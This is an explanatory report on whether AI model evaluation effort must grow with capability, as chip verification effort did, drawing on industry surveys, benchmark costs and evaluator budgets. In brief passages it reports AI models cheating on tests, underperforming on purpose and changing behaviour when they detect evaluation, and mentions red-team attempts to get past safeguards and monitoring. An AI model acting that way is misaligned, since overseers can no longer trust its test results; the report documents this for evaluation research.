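# Must the effort of evaluating AI models grow with their capability, as chip verification effort did?

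## What is being compared when AI evaluation is set beside chip verification?

Functional verification checks, before manufacture, that a chip's design does what its specification says. AI evaluation tests a model to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards work. Verification effort grew as chips became more complex, until it took about half of project time. The effort of evaluating frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, may grow in the same way, or it may stay roughly fixed per model. The answer matters for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in successive steps so that developers can correct the faults of one release before the next, because each step needs a new evaluation.

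### Checking a chip and testing a model

A chip's specification states what the chip must do but not how. Designers turn it into increasingly detailed descriptions, ending with a layout of transistors. InformIT's textbook chapter *Does Your Design Meet Its Specs?* describes verification as the reverse process, in which an engineer starts from the implementation and confirms that it meets the specification. Most verification is done in simulation. Engineers feed inputs to software that imitates the chip and compare its outputs with those the specification requires. A mismatch is a bug. The checking is usually done by engineers other than the designers, because someone who follows the designer's approach will make the same mistakes.

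Companies once made chips first and checked them afterwards. That became too expensive in the 1980s, and late in the decade new design languages and simulators let engineers check designs before manufacture (Wilson, 2008). A new mask set (the patterns from which a factory prints a chip) costs $1 million or more for a large chip, according to *Design Verification*, a University of Texas lecture (Abraham, 2020). A company that finds a bug after the masks are made may have to buy a new set, and its chip reaches the market late.

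AI evaluation takes more varied forms. Capability tests set a model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and record how many it completes. Behaviour tests look for tendencies such as cheating or underperforming on purpose. In safeguard tests, people try to get past the developer's protections, perhaps by coaxing the model into giving help it should refuse. One evaluation can combine several of these. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. It measured capabilities, used an AI system to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and asked OpenAI a checklist of questions to find out whether the measurements might be misleading. The review found many cases of cheating, and METR added in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

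Many frontier developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to determine which risk mitigations a model needs (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

### Three claims in one question

The claim that evaluation effort grows with capability may mean only that total spending rises. Spending can rise without any test becoming harder. For example, a developer that releases six models a year instead of three, and tests each the same way, doubles its spending on evaluation.

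The claim may instead be about evaluation's share of development. The well-known chip figure is also a share. A share can mislead because it depends on development as well as evaluation, so it can fall even while evaluation grows. If the cost of evaluating a model triples while the cost of developing it rises tenfold, the ratio of the two falls by 70%.

The most important claim for policy is that evaluation spending per model must rise for the results to stay adequate. It is also the hardest to test, because budgets show how much people spent rather than how much they needed to spend.

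"Adequate" here means good enough to support the decision that depends on the result. Chip engineers have long worked to a similar standard because they can't be certain that a design is correct. Abraham (2020), in *Introduction to Verification*, notes that a design with 300 state variables has more possible states than the universe has protons, so nobody checks them all. He lists the criteria Motorola used in 2001 for ending simulation and sending a design to manufacture, which included 40 billion random cycles without a bug, a falling rate of bug discovery and the arrival of a set date.

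The same evaluation can be adequate for one decision and useless for another. METR (2026) estimated that the length of software task Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completes half the time is about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That estimate is precise enough to decide whether the model can manage one-hour tasks, but not whether it has passed eight hours. Decisions that require higher reliability also take more evaluation effort at any level of capability. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, more than the roughly 170 tasks in its whole suite at the time.

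### Counting the effort

Evaluation effort breaks down as follows:

effort = cost of building tests + (models tested × questions per model × runs per question × cost per run)

A question is any single item that evaluators put to a model, from a multiple-choice query to a project that takes many hours. Evaluators repeat each question because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The cost per run covers computing and labour. Computing cost depends largely on how many tokens, or units of text, the model reads and writes, and providers price its use by the token. Evaluators also usually use tokens to measure test-time compute, which is the computing a model may use on a task during a test or in ordinary use. Labour cost covers the people who set up the runs and judge the results. An automated evaluator is an AI system that writes tests, runs them or judges the results in place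 of a person, which shifts some of the labour cost to computing.

METR, for example, launches six runs per task for each model, about 1,000 runs in all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The computers could in theory finish in about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people must check the runs that software or colleagues have flagged for possible cheating.

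The effort of building a test differs because evaluators spend it only once, however many models then take the test. To measure the difficulty of tasks in their original suite of 170, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people. These took 2,529 hours. The team tested 16 models, so the baselines alone took about 160 hours per model, and testing more models would lower that figure. The saving ends when the test becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them or put an upper limit on their ability. Evaluators must then build another test.

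The growth exponent condenses all this into one number, *a*, where effort is proportional to capability raised to the power *a*.

| Growth exponent | Effort when capability rises tenfold | Effort when capability rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×1 | ×1 |
| 0.5 | about ×3.2 | ×10 |
| 1 | ×10 | ×100 |

The exponent can be estimated roughly from two observations by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of efforts by the logarithm of the ratio of capabilities. If effort triples while capability rises tenfold, the exponent is about 0.48. When terms of the formula are multiplied, their exponents add. For example, if the number of runs stays fixed, the number of questions grows with exponent 0.2, and the effort per run grows with exponent 0.5, then the effort of testing one model grows with exponent 0.7. The effort of building tests is added to this product and has its own exponent, and in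 the long run whichever part grows faster dominates the total. If the price of a token falls while models improve, the exponent is lower when effort is measured in dollars than in tokens.

### A measure of capability

Calculating an exponent requires a number for capability, and the most usable one is the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Kwa and colleagues calculated the time horizon in four steps.

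1. They assembled software and research tasks that a computer can score, ranging from picking out a shell script in a list of four files (3 seconds for a person) to speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies (8 hours).
2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. For 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates.
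3. They had each model attempt every task about eight times as an agent, that is, working over many steps with tools such as a code runner or a browser. They marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a curve to each model's results and read off the task length at which its predicted chance of success is one half.

The curve is a logistic one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

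Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent of e is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the horizons four to six times shorter.

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times lower in tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

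The time horizon is useful for studying growth for two reasons. It covers a wide range, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, over which an ordinary test would have gone from too hard to saturated. It also permits ratios, which a percentage score does not. Over those years the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, an exponent of 1 means that effort also rises 3.3-fold a year, and an exponent of 0.5 means that it rises about 1.8-fold. Newer models have been harder to measure this way, and METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes.

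Still, capability has no natural unit like a transistor count. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises and count equally in a growth exponent.

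The choice of scale can even change the shape of the effort curve. If an index adds the same number of points for every doubling of the time horizon, effort proportional to the time horizon rises exponentially with the index, so no fixed exponent describes it. Chip verification has the same problem to some extent. Each added state variable doubles the number of possible states, so verification effort grows much more slowly relative to states than to transistors.

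ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Growth exponents are similarly robust, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the ratios, though errors that differ between models do not. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of eleven, so an exponent calculated from two neighbouring releases would mean little.

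One drawback is specific to the study of evaluation effort, which itself depends on task length. A person needs about ten hours to set a baseline on a ten-hour task. If evaluators keep the number of tasks fixed and lengthen them in proportion to the time horizon, the time spent on baselines grows with the horizon with an exponent of 1 by construction.

### Where chips and models differ

A chip has a written specification. In *Functional Verification*, Kaeslin takes from A. Richard Newton the question a designer must answer: "Have I indeed designed what I have asked for?" The specification may be incomplete. Abraham gives the example of Intel-compatible processors, where the difficulty is matching the behavior of Intel's own chips. But no comparable document covers everything a frontier model can do, so its evaluators are partly finding out what the developer has made.

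A chip also does not adapt to its tests. Some AI models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

The argument that evaluation effort must grow starts with the tasks used to test models. More capable models can complete longer tasks, so they saturate the old tests, and longer tasks cost more to build and run. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated and called for longer tasks.

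The argument that evaluation effort can stay roughly fixed starts with the decision being made, which may require only a yes or no at some threshold. The number of runs needed for a given precision depends on the success rate, not the length of the task. Longer tasks add effort to each run, but cheaper computing and automated evaluators might offset much of it.

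## How fast did chip verification effort really grow?

Verification effort grew much more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip. The average project's peak number of verification engineers was 2.4 times as high in 2020 as in 2007, while the number of transistors on a leading chip probably rose at least twentyfold. That implies effort grew as transistor count raised to a power of about 0.2 to 0.3. A power of 1 would mean effort grew in proportion to transistor count, and the semiconductor industry once feared it would grow much faster than that.

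### Why the industry expected an explosion

A chip's state is the combination of 0s and 1s in its storage bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible states, so *n* bits allow 2^*n*.

ITRS's *Design* (2001), a chapter of the semiconductor industry's technology forecast, applied this arithmetic to growing chips. A design with twice the transistors probably has twice the storage bits, which roughly squares the number of states it can reach. Transistor counts were growing exponentially, so in the worst case the number of states would grow doubly exponentially. Checking could be even harder where correctness depends on the order of the states.

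Interactions between features gave engineers another reason to worry. Ten features form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the work of checking every pair grows with an exponent close to 2. Some of the worst bugs do come from interactions. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* describes a fault that could leave parts of an Intel processor waiting for each other forever. It took 21 clock cycles to develop and involved logic written by several designers. Designers tend to work on separate areas, and Schubert considered it nearly impossible for them to think through every possibility to that depth.

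In 2001 ITRS reported that verification engineers already outnumbered designers, by two or three to one on the most complex projects. It warned that without major breakthroughs verification would be a "show-stopping barrier" to progress. ITRS's *Design* (2011) repeated the warning almost word for word. Between the two editions, processors had grown from tens of millions of transistors to more than a billion.

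### What engineers check instead of states

The state-space argument is about the effort of checking every possible state of a chip, which nobody does. Engineers instead list the conditions that seem worth testing, such as an error arriving while a queue is full, and record which of them have occurred in simulation. They call this record coverage and use it to direct further tests at the conditions that have not yet occurred.

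The work therefore grows with the list of conditions. IBM organised the verification of its POWER7 processor around a spreadsheet in which each line typically stood for something that needed its own set of tests (Ludden, 2010, *Mainline Functional Verification of IBM's POWER7 Processor Core*). A new feature adds lines, while an extra copy of an existing processor core adds transistors but few lines other than those for how the cores work together.

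Intel published an unusually detailed account of this work for the Pentium 4, which it launched in 2000. Bentley reports in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* that the chip had 42 million transistors and borrowed almost nothing from earlier implementations. By the time Intel sent the design to manufacture, its engineers were tracking almost 2.5 million conditions within individual units of the chip and more than 250,000 between units. Simulation had reached almost 90% of the conditions within units and 75% of those between them. The conditions within units could form about three trillion pairs, so the engineers had clearly selected the interactions that mattered.

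Verifying a single feature of the Pentium 4 took a dedicated team, which had five people at its peak. To save power, the chip stopped the clock in parts that were not in use. Intel's engineers identified about 350 separate conditions for stopping it and had to check that each one worked, kept working as the design changed and did not break anything else. The team filed more than 200 bugs.

The full validation team started with ten people who had worked on the earlier Pentium Pro. Intel hired about 60 more in 1997 and 1998, most of them new graduates, and at one point the original ten spent a quarter of their effort on recruitment. The Pentium Pro's own validation team may have had more than those ten people, so the team did not necessarily grow sevenfold from one processor to the next.

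Bug counts give a better comparison between generations, and bugs add to effort because someone has to trace each one to its cause. According to Schubert, Intel found 800 bugs before manufacture in the original Pentium, 2,240 in the Pentium Pro and 7,855 in the Pentium 4, and it projected about 25,000 for the next design. Bentley calls the rise from the Pentium Pro to the Pentium 4 a 350% increase, but the Pentium 4 had 3.5 times as many bugs, which is a 250% increase.

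Engineers can also prove mathematically that part of a design is correct for all inputs, which avoids checking its states one by one. Intel used such proofs on the Pentium 4's arithmetic and instruction decoding. The proofs exposed a multiplication error that would occur for only about one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of numbers. Intel simulated about 238 billion clock cycles in all. Even if every cycle had tried a new random multiplication, the chance of finding the error would have been about one in two billion.

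Proofs also have limits, and chip size is a poor predictor of them. ITRS noted in 2011 that no known method could verify some designs with fewer than a hundred storage elements, while engineers could easily verify others with thousands.

### What the industry surveys found

The best record of verification effort across the industry comes from surveys that Wilson Research Group has run since 2007, usually every two years. Mentor Graphics, a maker of chip design software that is now part of Siemens, sponsored them. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) presents results from 1,492 participants. The figures below are for chips with a fixed design, though the surveys also cover FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

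The table collects averages from several editions. Engineer counts are the peak number on a project. First-silicon success is the share of projects whose first manufactured version was good enough for production.

| Year | Project time spent on verification | Verification engineers | Design engineers | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 49% | 4.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2010 | 56% | 7.6 | 8.1 | – |
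| 2012 | 56% | 8.4 | 8.5 | – |
| 2014 | 57% | 11.0 | 10.1 | – |
| 2016 | 54% | 11.6 | 10.5 | 33% |
| 2018 | 53% | 11.0 | 10.5 | – |
| 2020 | 56% | 11.4 | 10.3 | – |
| 2022 | – | about 12 | about 12 | 24% |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 14% |
| 2026 | roughly half | – | – | 5% |

Verification's share of project time rose early and then levelled off. Siemens reported at the time that the average was 49% in 2007 and 56% in both 2010 and 2012. It has stayed roughly between 50% and 60% since. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, on the 2018 survey, called this stability remarkable given how much designs had grown.

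Headcount rose more, but most of the rise came before 2014. Siemens reports that until then the number of verification engineers grew by 12.8% a year and the number of design engineers by 3.7%. Both headcounts then stayed nearly flat. Over the whole period from 2007 to 2022, the rates were 6.2% and 2.7% (Siemens, *Part 8*, 2022).

Verification's share of the labour on a chip project is probably higher than the familiar figure of half of project time. Design engineers check designs too, and in 2020 they spent 47% of their time doing so. At that rate, ten designers do the work of almost five full-time verifiers, on top of the eleven already on the average team. With that work included, verification takes up about three quarters of the engineering labour at a project's peak. Any figure for AI evaluation's share of development cost will depend just as heavily on whose time it includes.

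Projects also vary widely around these averages. Siemens found that projects which spend little time on verification usually assemble already verified blocks, while those which spend a lot usually have many new blocks. It is not unusual for a processor project to have five verification engineers for each designer. Processors are probably a closer comparison for frontier models than the average chip is, because processors are among the chip industry's most complex products.

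Survey results from 2024 onward can't be reliably compared with earlier ones, because the participants may differ even though the wording of recurring questions stayed the same. Until 2022, Wilson Research Group recruited participants from industry lists, including the membership of Siemens' own training site. In 2024 it switched to a commercial sample provider and screened people for relevant experience, according to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). But Siemens' accounts of the change are inconsistent, since its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) gives industry lists as the source of that year's sample.

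The sponsor, Siemens, sells verification tools, so it also gains if companies consider verification difficult. Its *Navigating the new verification landscape of UCIe 4.0* links to news that it is buying another supplier, Breker Verification Systems, to extend its range. Foster states that the 2020 sample did not come from the company's customer list and that the study was double-blind. This reduces one source of bias, but the sponsor still chose the questions and interpreted the answers.

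### Working out the exponent

For chips, the growth exponent is ln(effort ratio) / ln(transistor ratio). For instance, if the engineer count doubles while the transistor count rises fiftyfold, the exponent is 0.69 / 3.91, or about 0.18.

The effort ratio comes from the surveys, but the transistor ratio has to come from other sources. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000. Ludden gives 276 million for IBM's POWER5 in 2004, 790 million for the POWER6 in 2007 and 1.2 billion for the POWER7 in 2010. Transistor counts in leading processors thus grew 29-fold in ten years, doubling about every two years. The first three rows below are based on the assumption that the surveyed chips grew at that rate throughout. The last row compares small and large designs in the 2020 survey, so it doesn't depend on this assumption.

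| Comparison | Verification engineers | Chip size | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2014 | ×2.3 | ×11 | 0.34 |
| 2014 to 2020 | ×1.04 | ×8 | 0.02 |
| 2007 to 2020 | ×2.4 | ×91 | 0.19 |
| Under 1 million gates and over 80 million gates, 2020 | ×3.7 | more than ×80 | at most 0.30 |

Assuming slower chip growth raises the exponent but leaves it far below 1. If chips doubled in size every three years instead of every two, the exponent for 2007 to 2020 would be 0.29 instead of 0.19. The average surveyed chip may well have grown more slowly than the leading processors, since a third of the designs in the 2020 survey had fewer than a million gates (the small circuits engineers use to build logic).

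The comparison by size is more reliable. Projects with fewer than a million gates averaged 4.7 verification engineers, and those with more than 80 million averaged 17.6. Every design in the second group was more than 80 times as large as every design in the first, so the exponent can't exceed ln(3.7)/ln(80), which is 0.30. This measures something slightly different from growth over time, because all these projects could use the tools of 2020.

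At an exponent of 0.2, a chip with ten times the transistors takes 1.6 times the engineers. At 0.3 it takes twice as many.

Exponents calculated over short periods are very unreliable. Between 2007 and 2010, the average verification team grew 1.6-fold and the transistor count of IBM's leading processor grew 1.5-fold, which gives an exponent of 1.1. But the 2010 processor, the POWER7, used an unusually compact type of memory, and IBM considered it equivalent to a chip with 2.7 billion transistors. Using that figure, the exponent is 0.37.

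Transistor count is also a poor guide to the effort a particular chip needs. Intel built up a team of about 70 to validate the Pentium 4, four times the 2020 average for designs above 80 million gates. Those designs were all far larger than the Pentium 4, since a gate typically consists of several transistors. But the Pentium 4 was almost entirely new, whereas a large modern design may consist mostly of repeated or previously verified blocks. If the same holds for AI models, effort will depend more on how many new abilities and safeguards evaluators have to check than on how large or generally capable a model is.

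### Computing, tools and reuse

Headcount doesn't include the computers that run the simulations. By the end of the Pentium 4 project, Intel had several thousand of them running around the clock at more than 90% of capacity, simulating 5 to 6 billion cycles a week. For an earlier IBM processor, a large team with hundreds of computers took a year to simulate 15 billion cycles, according to the University of Texas' *Functional Verification of Processors*. Intel simulated about 16 times as many cycles in total.

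Each cycle also takes more computing as designs grow, because the time needed to simulate one test input rises in proportion to the design's complexity, as ITRS noted in 2011. Even if the number of cycles never rose, total simulation computing would therefore grow roughly in proportion to complexity, an exponent of about 1. If the number of cycles also rises, the exponent exceeds 1.

The exponent for spending on computing is lower because each generation of chips made it cheaper to simulate the next. Intel's oldest machines simulated the complete Pentium 4 at about half a cycle per second. Machines with Pentium III processors ran the simulation at 3 to 5 cycles per second, and the first machines with Pentium 4 processors ran it at about 15.

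Cycle counts are hard to compare between projects because engineers can also load a design into special hardware that imitates it much faster than software does. In a presentation on the original Pentium, Koe reported running trillions of cycles before manufacture, at 300,000 cycles per second. That is more cycles than Intel later simulated for the much more complex Pentium 4. IBM's hardware for the POWER7 ran 1,700 times faster than software simulation.

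Peak headcount also leaves out how long a project lasted, how experienced the engineers were, and how much the verification software cost. The exponent for spending could therefore be higher than 0.2 or 0.3, but none of the surveys includes the figures needed to calculate it.

Abstraction, reuse and better tools kept the cost of chips far below the level implied by the state-space argument. Abstraction lets an engineer describe an operation such as addition in one line and leave software to work out the gates, so people have less to write and check. Reuse spreads the work of verifying a block over every chip that contains it. At Intel, one proof about the Pentium 4's memory logic originally took about 12 person-quarters. Schubert reports that adapting it with a newer proof tool took 5 for a first derivative of the chip and 1.5 for a second. ITRS estimated in 2011 that designing the hardware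 of a chip for portable consumer devices cost $25.7 million, and that it would have cost about $7.7 billion without the design innovations of 1993 to 2009. These figures cover all hardware design, and the larger one is hypothetical, because companies would have made simpler chips long before paying that much. Tools are still improving. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across the process.

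### Did the results hold up?

A low exponent is good news only if the chips still worked. According to Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), for most of the past twenty years the industry seemed to handle the extra complexity well enough to keep first-silicon success in a fairly stable range, though most projects still needed more than one attempt.

First-silicon success is no longer stable. It was 33% in 2016, according to Siemens, and 24% in 2022, according to SemiWiki. In 2024 it was 14%, then the lowest in two decades. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) reports 5%. The drop between 2022 and 2024 is hard to interpret because survey recruitment changed, but the earlier and later drops are each between surveys that recruited in the same way.

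The 2026 survey had 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on chips with a fixed design, so 5% is only about 16 projects. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) acknowledges that CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects were particularly well represented. If difficult designs made up a larger share than in 2024, that would explain part of the decline.

Foster does not claim to have found the cause of the decline. He points out that today's chips contain more processors and software and face more safety and security requirements, so a chip can fail even when every block works as specified. Experience may matter too, since the decline is especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and others that used to buy chips and now design their own, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Size alone is unlikely to explain the decline,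 because Siemens found that in 2014 and 2016 smaller designs were less likely than larger ones to succeed the first time. The makers of smaller designs may have had less experience, or less to lose from a second attempt.

The exponent therefore means different things in different years. Until about 2014 verification teams grew and results seem to have held fairly steady, so the exponent of 0.34 for those years is a rough estimate of the extra labour needed to keep pace. From 2014 to 2020 teams hardly grew and the exponent was close to zero, but first-silicon success fell by nine percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Better tools may have made up for some of the missing growth in staff, but evidently not all of it. The exponents for the later years are therefore too low as estimates of the effort that adequate results require, and the surveys can't show by how much.

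## What is spent on evaluating frontier models, and how has it changed?

The most expensive public tests cost roughly $10,000 per model, about the same as in 2022. Over the same period, running the best available model on a fixed set of questions has become much more expensive. Salaries probably cost more than computing, though. In total, evaluation probably costs a few percent as much as developing a frontier model, whereas verification takes about half of the project time for chips.

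### The price of one test

Published token prices are enough to calculate the cost of testing a model through its developer's API. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects such costs, some of which appear below. Each figure covers one run of the whole test, including any processors rented to run the model.

| Test | What the model has to do | Price of one evaluation |
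|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Answer questions in 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle an airline's customers | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 reported problems in real software | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

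HELM is a collection of question sets from Stanford University. Its cost range covers only the models that Stanford accessed through a paid interface. The models that Stanford ran on its own processors took 540 to 4,200 processor-hours each. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 per model.

GAIA, TAU-bench and SWE-bench test agents, and the cost of running them varies even more than HELM's. One reason is that token prices differ between models. In September 2025, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.1, while Google charged $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other main reason is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its steps. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A high price may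 therefore reflect a wasteful scaffold rather than a thorough measurement.

In PaperBench, a model has to reproduce the results of a machine learning paper from scratch, with 12 hours of processor time for each paper. OpenAI's o1 used about $400 worth of tokens per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Having a second model grade the work against 8,316 criteria added $1,320. Because many research groups can't afford the full test, OpenAI also made a version that leaves out running the code and costs about $4,200.

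*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is the best record of what a broad set of agent tests costs. It covers nine models, run on nine tests of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run and about $4,400 per model. The cost per model was only a third higher than HELM's three years earlier, although an average run used about 115,000 tokens.

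The $40,000 covers computing but not the work of a team of about thirty researchers. Before they built shared software, setting up a single test could take one person a week. They also had to discard the results of one scaffold after paying for the runs, because it had leaked test data to the models. They ran most of the combinations only once. Hugging Face estimates that running each one eight times, to show how consistent the agents are, would have brought the total to about $320,000.

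### The same questions, newer models

Comparing the prices of HELM and PaperBench can't show whether evaluation has become more expensive, because the tasks are so different. Answering an exam question takes a model far less work than reproducing a research paper. Part of any rise in price from older tests to newer ones is therefore due to evaluators wanting to know more. Isolating the change in price requires comparing what the same questions cost at different times.

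In 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, compared the cost of running the same seven tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on o1, a newer model that reasons at length before answering. Testing GPT-4o cost $109 and testing o1 cost $2,767, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. The cost was 25 times higher for o1 because it produced eight times as many tokens (44 million instead of 5.5 million) and each token cost about three times as much. The company spent about $430 per model on 12 reasoning models, but at most $30 per model on more than 80 others.

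A more systematic comparison comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*. They used three tests: GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs. The research group Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on them. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied those counts by the lowest market price of each model's tokens, which they took from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted this equation to the results for each test:

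log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time

The logit, log(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time at a given score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold a year on the mathematics problems. The estimate for software repairs was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval includes a price increase.

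By contrast, the price of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if the price of a token falls tenfold but a small improvement in the best score takes a hundred times as many tokens, a record score costs ten times as much.

The rise is much less certain than the fall, because only seven models set a record on the science questions and only five did on each of the other tests. If capability grew 3.3-fold a year, as the time horizon did between 2019 and 2025, the growth exponent for the best models would be between 0.9 and 2.4, meaning that the price of the same test would have grown about as fast as capability or considerably faster.

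Gundlach and colleagues found that, across all models regardless of score, the cost of running a test stayed level or increased. The average price of the software repairs, for instance, stayed roughly constant, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Evaluators who test a wide range of models have therefore seen a much smaller rise than those who test only the best. Frontier evaluation costs more almost by definition, because it tests each new ability when it first appears.

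These figures assume a single run per question and leave out the newest agent tests, which Gundlach and colleagues call "becoming prohibitively expensive". They also show the range of prices developers will pay for a score. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

The falling price of a given score still matters to evaluators, because it limits how long a result stays expensive. In the 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The same abilities would become cheap soon afterwards, and many more people could then use them. On this view, evaluators pay the high early price to learn about new abilities before they become widely available.

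### What evaluators spend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has by far the largest budget of the three best-known outside evaluators. DSIT (2025), the government department that runs it, allocated it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The department described this as enough to maintain current operations. A level budget buys less each year as salaries rise, so the government was then planning for slightly less evaluation.

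The government changed the plan after a year, announcing an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from 2027 to 2030, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

DSIT reported in the annual report for 2025/26 that AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models. Dividing the institute's budget by the number of models would overstate the cost of an evaluation, because AISI also advises governments, does its own research and has more than £15 million in grant funding.

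The US counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Members of Congress cited these figures in a letter asking for full funding, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In *NIST Budget Update*, agency officials Gates and Szakal (2026) gave the centre's current budget as $11 million and presented a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027.

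That increase had not arrived by November 2026. The centre still had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It had also lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings on particular models, problems that a larger budget alone would not solve.

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to the tax filing figures in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It took in $13.6 million, almost all from donations. It reported no income from services, so developers were not paying it for evaluations.

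METR's work has since expanded well beyond running tests. For a report on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. It also gathered confidential information on how the companies use and monitor their agents, and one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with making it possible to hire more people, including researchers, operations staff and policy staff. The price of a benchmark run includes almost none of the cost of this work.

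The largest gap in the record is what developers spend on their own evaluations. Developers test models throughout training, which can be expensive. The research group EleutherAI released 154 intermediate versions of each of its 16 small Pythia models, and Hugging Face cites an estimate that testing every version may cost more than the initial training. Frontier models cost far more to train, so testing as many versions of them would take up a much smaller share of their budgets.

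### The subsidy in free access

Outside evaluators often don't pay for the models they test. A theft disclosed by METR (2026) gave a rare indication of how much this free access can be worth. In March 2026 a thief obtained a key to METR's account with a developer and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. That is 15 times the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and about 7% of METR's total spending in 2024.

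The theft doesn't show how many tokens METR itself uses. But METR said its staff missed it partly because they were accustomed to evaluations that use large numbers of tokens. METR was also not paying, so no bill or spending limit stopped the thief.

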